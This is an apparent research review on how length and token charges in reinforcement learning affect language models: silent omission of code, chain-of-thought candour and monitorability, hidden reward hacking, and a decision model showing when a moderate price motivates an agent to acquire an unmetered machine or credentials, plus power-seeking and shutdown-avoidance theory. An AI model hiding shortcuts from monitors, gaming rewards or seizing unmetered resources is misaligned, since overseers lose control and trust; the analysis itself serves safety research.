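The reward can also favour a quick method that is less accurate. Suppose that half of the right answers in a group come from a careful method and half from a quick one, and that all answers by the same method have the same length. At α = 0.4, a right answer gets a reward of 0.71 if it comes from the careful method and 0.89 if it comes from the quick one. If the careful method succeeds 94% of the time, its average reward is 0.67, and the quick method matches this with a success rate of only 75%. Training on the spelling task would probably have discouraged skimming if skimming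 kept missing the mistake. The model never trained on that task, so it may have learned to skim on mathematics problems that quick methods often solve.

The test used one text with one mistake, and the ten-point gap is about 2.3 times its standard error, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger. It also compared the trained model with the model before any reinforcement learning. Comparing it with a model trained for the same number of steps without a penalty would show how much of the drop came from the penalty.

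### Leaving out code that didn't need to change

The researchers found another kind of shortcut in a set of programming tasks. In each task, the model received the code for a class, a group of related functions called methods. It had to turn one method into a separate function, update any code that used it and return the complete result. The researchers ran each task 50 times and compared the original Qwen3-4B, a version trained without a length penalty, and a version trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and then 60 more at α = 0.6.

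The heavily penalised version did much worse on two of the tasks. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but often stopped just before the place where the old method had been, leaving out the rest of the class.

In both tasks, the missing methods needed no changes, so the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need editing. The model's performance then recovered fully. It had apparently been skipping text it only had to copy, and it still made the edits that mattered.

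The researchers regard this as mild laziness because the model did the substantive part of the job. But if a user replaced the old file with the model's output, any program that relied on the missing methods would stop working.

Part of the cause may be that the penalty in these runs covered the answer as well as the reasoning, so copying a line of code into the answer added as much to the penalty as writing a line of reasoning. The formula that DeepSeek published for V4.1-Flash penalizes only reasoning tokens, which would give a model less incentive to shorten the code it delivers. The experiment didn't compare the two methods.

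The model never wrote in its reasoning that it was going to leave anything out. The researchers gave the reasoning to another language model and asked whether it could detect the coming omission, and the second model could not.

### Shorter refusals, similar conversation

Training models to be brief also seems to have changed how they refused requests more than how often they refused. The researchers gave 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception to Qwen3-4B and Nemotron, which they had trained themselves, and to the 7B DeepSeek model that Arora and Zanette had trained. Refusals without an explanation became more common in all three, by about 5 percentage points in Qwen3-4B, 8 in the DeepSeek model and 3 in Nemotron, while refusals with an explanation became less common. The share of requests that the models complied with changed only slightly, rising in some models and falling in others.

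In ordinary conversation, Qwen3-4B answered very similarly whether or not it was trained with the penalty, according to a language model that compared the two versions on 100 real user requests. The comparison covered confident falsehoods, confused or contradictory answers, hostile language, and too much or too little information. A sample of 100 is too small to detect modest changes, though. For example, a rise in one fault from 5% of answers to 10% could easily be due to chance.

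The models in all these tests have four to eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. A larger model might be better at judging when a shortcut is safe, or at finding shortcuts that a grader misses.

### Is shorter reasoning less candid?

Developers use a model's written reasoning to look for misbehaviour that its final answer doesn't reveal. This works only if the reasoning reflects what led to the answer, and a model trained to be brief might leave out the steps that would reveal the misbehaviour.

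A common test of this uses a planted hint. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with an added remark, such as that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably influenced it. The score is the share of these switches in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. The test is imperfect because a model sometimes changes its answer by chance.

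Arora and Zanette ran this test on 5,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They counted an acknowledgement whenever the reasoning contained a word such as "Stanford" or "professor".

| Model | Share of switches that mention the hint |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 62% |
| α = 0.05 | 58% |
| α = 0.1 | 48% |
| α = 0.2 | 52% |
| α = 0.4 | 52% |
| Ordinary model without long reasoning | 30% |

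They conclude that compressing the reasoning generally makes it less faithful, though still more faithful than an ordinary model's. The decline doesn't closely track the strength of the penalty, since the lowest score is at α = 0.1. The table also has no row for training without a penalty, so some of the decline might come from the training itself.

The 2026 experiment reached the opposite conclusion using a stricter definition of candour. A language model read the reasoning and counted it as candid only if it presented the hint as a reason for the answer. A response that mentioned the professor's view but presented the answer as independently worked out did not count. By this measure, candour rose as the penalty got stronger, including in the same models that Arora and Zanette had tested. When the researchers counted mentions instead, they reproduced the earlier results within the margin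 of error for all but one of those models, so most of the disagreement comes from how candour was scored.

This made-up example shows how both results can be true of the same model. It divides 100 switches to the hinted answer into three groups.

| What the reasoning contains | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the hint as a reason | 25 | 35 |
| Mentions the hint but claims independence | 37 | 17 |
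| Doesn't mention the hint | 38 | 48 |

Mentions of the professor fall from 62 to 52, while admissions of relying on the hint rise from 25 to 35. The penalised model is harder to monitor if any mention of the professor triggers a closer look, because more of its switches don't mention the hint at all. But if the monitor assumes the model's explanation is true, the penalised model is easier to monitor, because it gives a false explanation less often.

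The stricter score also rose in Qwen3-4B and Nemotron as training went on. Short responses may already have been more candid, and the penalty may only have made them more common. To test this, the researchers used the original model's candour at each length to calculate what its average would be if its responses were as short as the trained model's. For the most heavily penalised Qwen3-4B, this left about 59% of the increase unexplained. The trained model was more candid than the original even in responses of equal length, and the researchers found no convincing reason for this.

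They also asked the models directly whether the hint had been a significant input. They put the question in two forms, with yes as the admission in one and no in the other, so that a tendency to say yes would not distort the score. The penalised model was more likely to admit using the hint when its reasoning had mentioned it. It was also more likely than the original model to admit this when both read the same reasoning, written by the original. This is a useful second measure because it doesn't depend on how a judge interprets a passing mention. But it still concerns the same kind of hint, and changing only the hint's position in the prompt could change the candour scores considerably.

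Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, show why a model trained with a length penalty should be compared with one trained without it. They trained two small models for correctness and format, without a length penalty, and found that the reasoning often became easier to monitor in the first 300 steps. Later gains were smaller, and when the training used only mathematics, the monitorability score then fell slightly. If they had also penalized length, someone comparing the trained models only with the originals would have attributed these changes to the penalty. Part of the early gain seems to come from increased attention to the prompt, which is also where a hint appears. Xiong and colleagues cite other controlled experiments with length penalties, by MacDermott and colleagues, so the hint results are not the only evidence on the question.

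### Longer reasoning gives a monitor more to read

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a broader test than hints, with 13 evaluations that cover misbehaviour such as cheating and flattery as well as ordinary problem-solving. *Monitorability* here means how well a monitor can predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a programming task.

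The metric comes from the accompanying paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*. It multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI found that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and that reading their reasoning worked much better than reading only their actions and answers. It also found that a smaller model reasoning at length could come close to the ability of a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation to do this, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Charging for tokens pushes developers towards brief reasoning from a larger model instead.

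OpenAI lists limits on reasoning time or tokens among the ways that reinforcement learning could harm monitorability. But in two of its large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. OpenAI doesn't say whether those runs penalized length, so they are weak evidence about whether length penalties harm monitorability.

The evidence linking length to monitorability also comes mostly from changing how long an existing model reasons, not from training it to write less. Lowering the effort setting leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas training with a penalty changes them and might alter what the model writes at any given length, as it apparently did in the 2026 experiment. Xiong and colleagues found that a larger token limit during training could improve performance but reduce the gains in monitorability. More reasoning can therefore help a monitor when a model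 is in use without being the best goal for training.

If brief reasoning leaves out something important, asking about it afterwards may recover some of it. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint or done something "sketchy", with the original reasoning still in view. The questions helped the monitor most at low reasoning effort. The monitor gained less when it saw only the model's replies than when it also saw the new reasoning, so the replies left out some useful information. An operator could save tokens on most tasks and ask follow-up questions only about the suspicious ones.

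### When the penalty falls on the content

Some training rewards teach models to hide what they are doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run in which the model's written reasoning affected its reward. The run didn't contribute to any released model. Google looked for *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without properly doing the task.

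*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the report's figures. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to the signs in the solutions, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

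In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the other run.

A length penalty puts much less pressure on a model to hide a shortcut than a grader that penalises admissions. Suppose two rollouts use the same shortcut in a programming task and pass the tests, but only one contains a 20-token sentence admitting it. The grader might take away half a point for that sentence, while a length penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens would take away 0.001. A false explanation of the same length would lose just as much under the length penalty, so the model gains nothing by lying instead, though it gains slightly by leaving out any explanation.

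*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* likewise treats the type of reward as the main thing to examine, because reasoning has stayed readable under some kinds of training pressure but not others. But even when the reward doesn't punish admissions, a model's reasoning can omit the shortcuts a monitor is looking for. Qwen3-4B left whole methods out of a file without mentioning this in its reasoning, although its reward never depended on whether it disclosed a shortcut.

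## Does a price per unit remove the reason to acquire resources?

Charging an agent for each token or call gives it a reason to use less, but not always a reason to acquire less. A small decision model helps separate these two incentives. It assumes the agent always picks the plan with the highest expected reward, so it shows which plans a charge favours, but a real language model may behave differently.

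### A limit on spending

Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the agent loses λ for each unit it uses, whatever the outcome. A unit could be a token, a call or a second. The expected reward of a plan is

chance of success − λ × expected units

The agent can always stop immediately and get at least 0, so this expression can't be negative for an optimal plan. Therefore λ × expected units ≤ chance of success ≤ 1, and the expected number of units is at most 1/λ.

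At 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, the limit is 20,000 tokens. If an immediate guess, which uses no tokens, is right 60% of the time, only 0.40 of reward is left to gain, and the limit falls to 8,000. At the price Xiang and colleagues used, one ten-millionth per token, the limit is at least ten million tokens, which would hardly restrain the agent.

The limit applies to the average across attempts, so a single attempt can exceed it. Suppose λ is 0.01 and each unit of work has a 2% chance of finishing the task. Until the task is finished, another unit is always worth using, because it adds 0.02 in expected reward and deducts 0.01. The agent needs 50 units on average, well under the limit of 100, but about 13% of attempts go past 100. The agent still gains by continuing in those attempts, because the reward deducted for earlier units is lost whether or not it stops.

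The proof also requires charging the agent for failed attempts. Many of the rewards described earlier apply the charge only to correct answers, so that the model doesn't give up on hard problems. This table shows how many units would be worth using for a 1% chance of success, if the alternative is to fail for certain with no charge.

| Rule, with λ = 0.01 | Most units worth using |
|---|---|
| Every attempt pays λ per unit | 1 |
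| Only successes pay λ per unit | Just under 100 |
| Only successes pay, and never more than 0.2 | No limit |

The last rule resembles Arora and Zanette's reward with α at 0.2, under which a success that uses many tokens always scores higher than a failure that uses few. Capping the deduction has a similar effect, even if failures are charged too. If the charge stops rising at 0.5, a plan that succeeds 60% of the time scores higher on average than certain failure, however long the plan is.

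### Thirty units for the price of four

Even where the limit holds, it covers only the units that the developer counts. Suppose an agent has done some work and would succeed 60% of the time if it stopped now. Thirty more units of work would raise this to 80%. The agent can do them at the price λ per unit, or it can use four charged units to get into a machine that the developer doesn't meter and do the thirty units there. The table leaves out the charge for the earlier work, which is the same in every case.

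| λ | Stop | Buy 30 units | Acquire the machine | Lead of acquiring over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.70 | 0.60 | 0 |

With no price, the agent has no reason to use the machine, because its own tools are free and just as good. A moderate price gives it a reason. The four units for access don't use up the whole gain until the price reaches 0.05.

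In this example, the motive to acquire the machine is strongest at a price of about 0.0067, where acquiring leads by 0.17. Below that price, the lead grows with λ because acquiring saves 26 charged units. Above it, buying the extra units is no longer worthwhile, so the agent chooses between acquiring the machine and stopping, and a higher price makes the machine less attractive. Removing the motive takes a price 7.5 times as high, at which the agent also wouldn't make five legitimate calls to raise its chance of success by 20 points.

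The table assumes that the agent can buy as much as it likes. If it has already reached a hard cap, it can't buy the thirty units at all, so the cap creates a motive to acquire resources that a price can only weaken. Acquiring then beats stopping by 0.20 with no price, 0.18 at a price of 0.005, 0.16 at 0.01 and 0 at 0.05.

Metering work on the acquired machine removes the motive to acquire it. The agent then pays for 34 units, four for access and 30 for the work, compared with 30 for buying, so buying is cheaper at any positive price per unit. Acquiring stays cheaper if the meter records less than about 87% of the work on the new machine.

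A developer might find it easier to charge the agent once, when it gains access to the machine, than to meter everything it does afterwards. With a single charge of 34 units, acquiring the machine is a bad choice for one task. But if the agent also uses it for a second task of the same kind, it pays 34 units for both, compared with 60 for buying. At λ = 0.01, its expected reward over the two tasks is 1.26 if it acquires the machine and 1.20 if it stops early both times. However large the single charge is, acquiring becomes worthwhile with enough later tasks. At λ = 0.05, this happens from the ninth task.

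Training normally scores each rollout separately and resets the environment afterwards, so a machine the agent acquires in one rollout doesn't increase its reward in the next. The calculation for several tasks therefore applies mainly to long tasks with many parts, or to an agent that has come to pursue results beyond the current rollout.

Checking directly for acquisition could work better than adjusting the price. If the developer caught 22% of the acquisitions in the single-task example and gave those rollouts no credit for success, acquiring would no longer be the best choice at any λ.

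### What the theorems on power-seeking add

The example covers one reward in one situation. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies which actions are best under most possible rewards. It defines a state's power as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose every state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent that must stay in one state gets 1/2 per step on average. If it can choose between two states to stay in, it takes the better one and gets 2/3 on average.

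Their main proof relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the options on the right include a copy of every option on the left, plus others. If a reward function makes going left optimal, swapping the rewards of the states on the left with those of their copies on the right makes going right optimal. Each reward function that makes going left optimal therefore has a partner that makes going right optimal, and some that make going right optimal have no such partner. The same argument applies to shutdown, since an agent that has shut down can occupy only one state.

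To make the agent prefer fewer options, the charge has to fall on having them. In the small example, the agent can settle in one state on the left or either of two on the right. With random rewards, going right is better for two thirds of reward functions. A charge of 0.30 per step on both sides doesn't change this share, because it lowers the reward from every option equally. The same charge on only the right side reduces the share to about 38%. A price on use resembles the charge on both sides if the agent would use about as much with or without the extra options.

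Turner and colleagues' result concerns optimal policies, and they leave its extension to learned policies for later work. Gaining power can also be a detour that an optimal agent avoids, as in the example, where the agent gains nothing from the machine at a price of 0.05. The claim about "most" reward functions counts every way of shuffling rewards among the states, even shuffles that would attach the charge to something irrelevant. A developer uses one particular reward, and the theorem alone doesn't show whether that reward favours acquiring resources.

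Turner's extension to suboptimal agents covers decision procedures that are easy to redirect towards different goals. Turner also shows that as the power at stake increases, a larger share of possible settings leads to power-seeking, but presents no method that reliably prevents it.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the argument to trained agents. They assume that an agent learns a goal, which could be any of the *training-compatible goals*, meaning those under which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so an agent whose goal is to get the coin behaves the same as one whose goal is to reach the end, until somebody moves the coin.

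They then put the agent in a situation unlike any in training, where it can shut down or carry on. For any training-compatible goal that makes shutting down optimal, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward of another state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. The new goal is still compatible with training, since neither state appeared there, but it makes carrying on optimal because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly instead of once. If there are n suitable states to swap with, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals avoid shutdown. When n is 9, that is at least nine in ten.

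A price per unit could weaken this result, because the proof assumes that no state has a negative reward. If an agent has learned to count each unit it uses as a loss, continuing may lose it more reward than it gains, and returning to a state a hundred times multiplies the loss. The swap then no longer guarantees that avoiding shutdown is better.

The same framework also gives a reason to be unsure what a price teaches. An agent that has paid for each search might have learned to want few searches, little use of any resource, or a low recorded total. If the metered search tool was the only resource in training, these goals all produce the same behaviour there, so all of them are training-compatible. They lead to different behaviour once the agent finds an unmetered machine. An agent that wants few searches has no reason to avoid the machine, one that wants to use little of any resource does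 have a reason, and one that wants a low recorded total would prefer the machine to its own tools.

Krakovna and Kramar prove their theorem only for shutdown, so a claim about acquiring resources would need its own argument. They also assume that training picks at random among the compatible goals, which they list as a simplification for later work to relax. Training might well favour simple goals, or goals close to something the model had already learned from text. In that case the nine-in-ten figure wouldn't apply, but it would still be unclear what the model had learned from the price.

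### Charging for a gain in ability

*Attainable utility preservation*, the method in Turner's thesis that charges an agent for changing its abilities, comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. It uses a set of other goals, which can be random, and estimates the highest total reward that the agent could still obtain on each. The agent's reward for an action is

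task reward − w × (total change in these abilities ÷ total ability if the agent does nothing)

The change is the difference between acting and doing nothing for that step. Gains and losses both count as positive amounts, so they can't cancel out. The weight w sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.67 by default in the experiments.

Suppose an agent that did nothing could score 10, 20 and 30 points on three other goals, and taking over a second machine would raise these scores to 15, 30 and 45. The total change is 30, half of the original 60, so the penalty is 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.34. In the earlier example with λ at 0.01, this would cut the expected reward for acquiring from 0.76 to about 0.43, below the 0.60 for stopping. Using a few more tokens from a large supply would hardly change the agent's abilities, so the penalty would be almost zero.

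Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it, even though a more capable agent might be more useful. They explain the choice with a case of shutdown. If an agent expects someone to switch it off, hiding in the factory leaves it much more able to pursue any goal than doing nothing would. A rule that penalized only losses of ability would not penalize hiding. The same reasoning applies to resources, because acquiring them is also a gain.

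The tests used five small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without doing damage, such as getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. The agents did well even when their other goals were randomly generated, and as few as five of these goals were enough. One world had an off-switch that would end the episode unless the agent disabled it within two steps, and the simplest version of the method failed this test.

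The penalty failed because it looked only one step ahead. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now changes the agent's abilities very little. With the default settings, the penalty is 1 because it compares staying on with staying on for one step less. It would be 250 if it compared staying on with being off. The suggested remedy is to simulate enough steps of inaction for the shutdown to happen before comparing abilities.

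That remedy wouldn't work for every acquisition. Suppose an agent finds a password in a file that will still be there next week. After nine simulated steps of inaction, it could still take the password on the tenth, so its estimated abilities are almost the same whether or not it takes the password now. The penalty of 0.34 in the example therefore depends on the machine being available only once. To penalize taking resources that stay available, the comparison would have to rule out acquiring them later.

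The weight is as hard to set as a price. When w was greater than 1, the agents never reached the goal, because reaching it ended the episode and removed their ability to pursue any other goal. The penalty for losing that ability was larger than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

Nobody has a reliable way to calculate how well a language model with a browser could pursue thirty other goals after each click. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces these calculations with scoring functions of any kind and adjusts the weight as the agent works. It limits how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run by using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that turn a record of past errors into a guarantee about future ones. To apply this to resource acquisition, a developer would need a score that rises when an agent obtains a credential, and a way to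 recognize which cases matter.

### Training can reward only what happens

The decision model leaves out how an agent would come to acquire resources. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that appears in rollouts, so if the agent never acquires resources in any rollout, a charge can't directly make it do so more often.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, state this exactly, using a formula from evolutionary biology called the Price equation (after a person, and unrelated to prices). For a trait that an observer can judge from the prompt and output, it is

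change in how common the trait is = covariance of the trait with reinforcement

Here reinforcement means a rollout's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose one rollout in 1,000 acquires an outside resource, and an update makes such rollouts 20% more likely. Their share then rises from 0.10% to 0.12%. If no rollout acquires a resource, the covariance between reinforcement and acquisition is zero and the share can't change, however much reward acquisition would have earned.

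A trait can also become more common during training without being part of the reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Training had reinforced following hints because it was correlated with answering correctly. Resource acquisition could become more common in the same way if the rollouts that contained it tended to succeed at a low charge.

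How often a model acquires resources during training depends partly on its environment. DeepSeek's training run for R1-Zero contained about 5.3 million rollouts, so a behavior that occurs once in a million attempts would have appeared about five times. But the model only answered questions in text, so it had nothing outside to acquire. An agent that trains with a browser, a command line and other people's files has more opportunities.

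A model that never acquired resources during training might still do so later. The Price equation holds for all the outputs a model could produce, and an update based on sampled rollouts can also change the probability of outputs outside the sample, because the same weights produce them all. After learning to be brief on mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B skimmed a text it was checking for spelling mistakes, a task it had never trained on. A model that learned to look among permitted tools for ways to reduce its charges might also look beyond those tools.

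*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it in experiments with several models and training pipelines. A developer might use such measurements to find out whether charging for resource use makes resource acquisition more common.

### When a price does restrain an agent

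A price discourages acquisitions that take a lot of metered effort much more than it discourages copying a password from a file that the agent already has open. If access to the machine took 25 units instead of four, acquiring would never lead by more than 0.03, and it would stop being worthwhile at a price of 0.008 instead of 0.05. Opening accounts, earning money and renting servers might take 500 steps, which would be worthwhile for a gain of 20 points in one task only if λ were below 0.0004. Planning also uses tokens, so a length penalty discourages an agent from even thinking through such a scheme.

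Prices may also reduce resource acquisition by leading the agent to make fewer calls. If each call has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up a usable credential, an agent that makes 30 calls per task will find one in about 3% of tasks, and an agent that makes 10 will find one in about 1%. Making fewer calls helps whether or not the agent tends to look for credentials, but a price that makes the agent more inclined to use what it finds could cancel the benefit.

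A price also gives an agent less reason to build up reserves than a hard cap does. An agent that might run out of a resource has a reason to acquire more before it needs it. If the agent can always buy another unit at the same price, stockpiling helps only if it is cheaper than buying units as needed. This is a good argument for pricing legitimate resources moderately and keeping them available, as long as the developer can also meter or block the alternatives.

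The most favourable possibility is that charging for some resources teaches a model to be sparing with all of them. Two results on length hint at this. Su and Cardie's model stayed brief after its charge had fallen to about zero, and the model in *LEASH* wrote less on kinds of task where it had never been charged for tokens. Writing less is very different from leaving a server alone. But if an agent carried the habit over to an unmetered machine, it would treat the work there as costing thirty units, and at every positive price, acquiring the machine would look worse than buying.

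## Has anyone measured whether charges reduce resource-seeking?

Probably nobody has measured this. Four searches of arXiv found no experiment that varies the charge and then measures resource-seeking. The searches covered only papers posted since June 2025, so an earlier paper or a source outside arXiv may describe one.

Researchers have varied charges and measured resource-seeking, but in separate studies. Lamb and colleagues varied the reward for keeping to a budget, but they measured spending and success with tools the agent already had. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes training a small model to query outside help under three strengths of charge. The charge mainly changed which kind of call the model made, and at the highest strength training began to discourage some successful rollouts. The developers had provided every call the model could make, so this result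 is also about resource use rather than resource-seeking.

Other studies measure acquisition but don't vary a charge. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a Linux machine for 2,800 tasks in total and used a language model to flag actions that went beyond the task. Scores for resource acquisition averaged 0.87%. They ran every model at its default level of reasoning and left the effect of reasoning effort to later work.

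Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models office-style tasks with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent had to submit a training job before a deadline and could use an account that nobody had assigned to it. In another, it could cover a budget shortfall by moving another team's cloud credits without approval. A program scored each attempt from the final state of the environment rather than from what the agent wrote. Agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1%). That count also includes shortcuts that didn't involve taking resources, such as disabling shutdown controls.

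### One model at sixteen points in its training

The closest evidence on how training changes such behaviour comes from *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026). RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check on a mathematical answer. Alparslan and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model whose developers released checkpoints (saved versions) from throughout its training.

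Yufei He and colleagues created InstrumentalEval in 2025 to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 written scenarios in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one scenario, the model is organising a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend, and it has to explain how it would handle them. The model only writes a response and can't take any actions.

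None of the six groups is specifically about acquiring resources. Hacking and self-copying come closest, but Alparslan and colleagues don't report results for each group. With an average of about 13 scenarios per group, the overall rate could fall substantially without any change in hacking or self-copying.

GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as instrumental. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses as a check. The table shows the four most important checkpoints. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from worked examples and then from pairs of better and worse responses (preference tuning).

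| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses, of 76 | Rate | Agreement between the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After worked examples | 19 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After preference tuning | 29 | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 35 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as an early rise followed by a decline, but reinforcement learning may not have caused the rise. The rate was already 38.2% when reinforcement learning began, and it averaged 38.0% over the nine checkpoints from step 50 to step 450. The peak at step 200 could easily be noise, since one response changes the rate by 1.3 points and the rate was 34.2% at the checkpoint just before. A simpler reading is that preference tuning raised the rate, the first few hundred steps of reinforcement learning left it unchanged, and the later steps lowered it.

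The later fall is harder to attribute to chance. Between the model trained only on worked examples and the final model, instrumental responses disappeared in 13 scenarios and appeared in three. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though only its first and last checkpoints were tested.

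The two judges agreed on 68.75% of labels on average, which Alparslan and colleagues call moderate. But the second judge, Gemini, may provide hardly any support, because the published figures for the first and last checkpoints are consistent with it scoring every response zero. It would then agree with GPT-4o only on the responses GPT-4o didn't flag. Those make up 75.0% of responses at the first checkpoint and 88.2% at the last, which match the published agreement rates. The average gap between the judges' scores would also equal GPT-4o's own average score, as it does at both checkpoints (0.303 and 0.224). Agreement may therefore have risen only because GPT-4o flagged fewer responses. The evidence for the decline would then depend on GPT-4o's labels alone, and no human has yet checked a sample of them.

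### OLMo-3 did not pay for tokens

A charge for tokens can't explain the fall, because the model's training doesn't seem to have included one. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes rewards for correct mathematics, working code, following instructions and good conversation, but no length term. Rollouts had a hard cap of 32,768 tokens. The developers tried a length-control reward based on Aggarwal and Welleck's work but did not find it useful. Responses became longer over the run as a whole.

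Every checkpoint came from the same run, so even if the recipe had included a length penalty, there would be no penalty-free run for comparison.

Something else in the training must have lowered the rate. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a model gains little by deceiving anyone or gathering resources when a program checks its mathematics answers, and that training may focus the model on reasoning that earns reward. They also mention constraints that keep a model close to an earlier version of itself, but the OLMo-3 developers removed the usual one from the reinforcement learning stage.

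Refusals may have contributed too. Over the same stage, the model's success at resisting harmful prompts designed to get round its safeguards rose from 27.5% to 39.0%. More than half of the InstrumentalEval scenarios use openly harmful language, so a model that had become more cautious might decline some of them. But harmful wording and related features of the prompts explained only about 15% of the variation in scores, so refusals are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

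The training also did not make the model family better behaved in general. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured how often models exploit flaws in a task, for example by logging an invalid sale to reach a quota. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, this rate rose by about a third between the worked-example stage and the final version, while its InstrumentalEval rate fell by more than a third. A model can apparently write fewer instrumental plans while taking more improper shortcuts.

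### How a short answer can pass for restraint

If somebody ran InstrumentalEval on a model trained with a length penalty, the score could fall even if the model were just as inclined to seek resources. The judge can flag only what the model writes, and shorter responses contain fewer sentences that could reveal a plan.

For example, if each 100 tokens of a response had a 3% chance of containing something the judge would flag, a 1,000-token response would have a 26% chance of counting as instrumental and a 400-token response would have a 12% chance. The rate would fall by more than half even though the model was no less inclined to make such plans. Real responses are less regular, because a model may state its whole plan in the first sentence, but the drop in this example is about as large as the one from OLMo-3's first checkpoint to its last.

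Length can affect the scores a language model assigns to text. *How2Everything* (2026) reports training Qwen3 models to write step-by-step instructions, with and without a reward for staying near a reference length. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.0 without the length reward, writing about 149 tokens per answer, and 48.6 with it, writing about 97. The score measures the quality of instructions, so we can't tell from it how strongly length affects InstrumentalEval scores.

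In an extreme case, the written reasoning can almost disappear. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a length penalty that applied whether or not the output was good. The share of responses with any explicit reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, which would leave almost nothing for a judge looking for scheming in that model's reasoning. The quality of the model's queries also ended slightly below where it started.

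Response length may have affected the OLMo-3 study's results in a different way. Alparslan and colleagues cut every response off at 1,024 tokens, but the reasoning models' rollouts in training averaged more than 10,000, so the judge may often have read only the start of an unfinished piece of reasoning. If later checkpoints took longer to reach a plan, fewer plans would appear before the cut-off and the rate would fall. Longer reasoning could then be mistaken for restraint in this test, as shorter reasoning could be in another. This is an inference, since the paper gives neither the length of the responses nor the share that reached the limit.

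Counting actions instead of words removes part of the problem, but an agent that gives up early also has fewer chances to misbehave. In Azarm and colleagues' experiments, Grok 4 Fast usually tried a difficult task for four or five turns and then moved on. It never opened the files containing the tests in 1,576 commands, and it misbehaved the least of the seven models. It also completed at most 43% of its tasks, compared with up to 75% for GPT-5.2, which misbehaved much more.

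Across all seven models, the judge flagged power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and in 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Some of this difference is circular, because doing more than a task requires takes more turns. Harder tasks may also prompt more power-seeking. But if a charge halved the number of turns, we would expect fewer flagged actions even if the agent's tendency to seek power hadn't changed.

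Fewer calls and lower bills are weaker evidence still, because they measure use and not acquisition.

Tests of reasoning effort give only a rough idea of what to expect from charges. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they compared exploited flawed tasks more often at high effort than at low effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. But two Claude models exploited the tasks at least as often with reasoning switched off as at any other setting, so less reasoning doesn't always mean better behaviour. These tests also changed only the effort setting, not the training.

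### An experiment that could tell them apart

A useful experiment would train several copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, changing only the size of the charge. It would need more than two charge levels, because in the earlier decision model the motive to acquire an unmetered machine was strongest at a moderate charge, and comparing only zero with a high charge could miss it. Each level would also need several training runs, because results vary between runs with the same reward.

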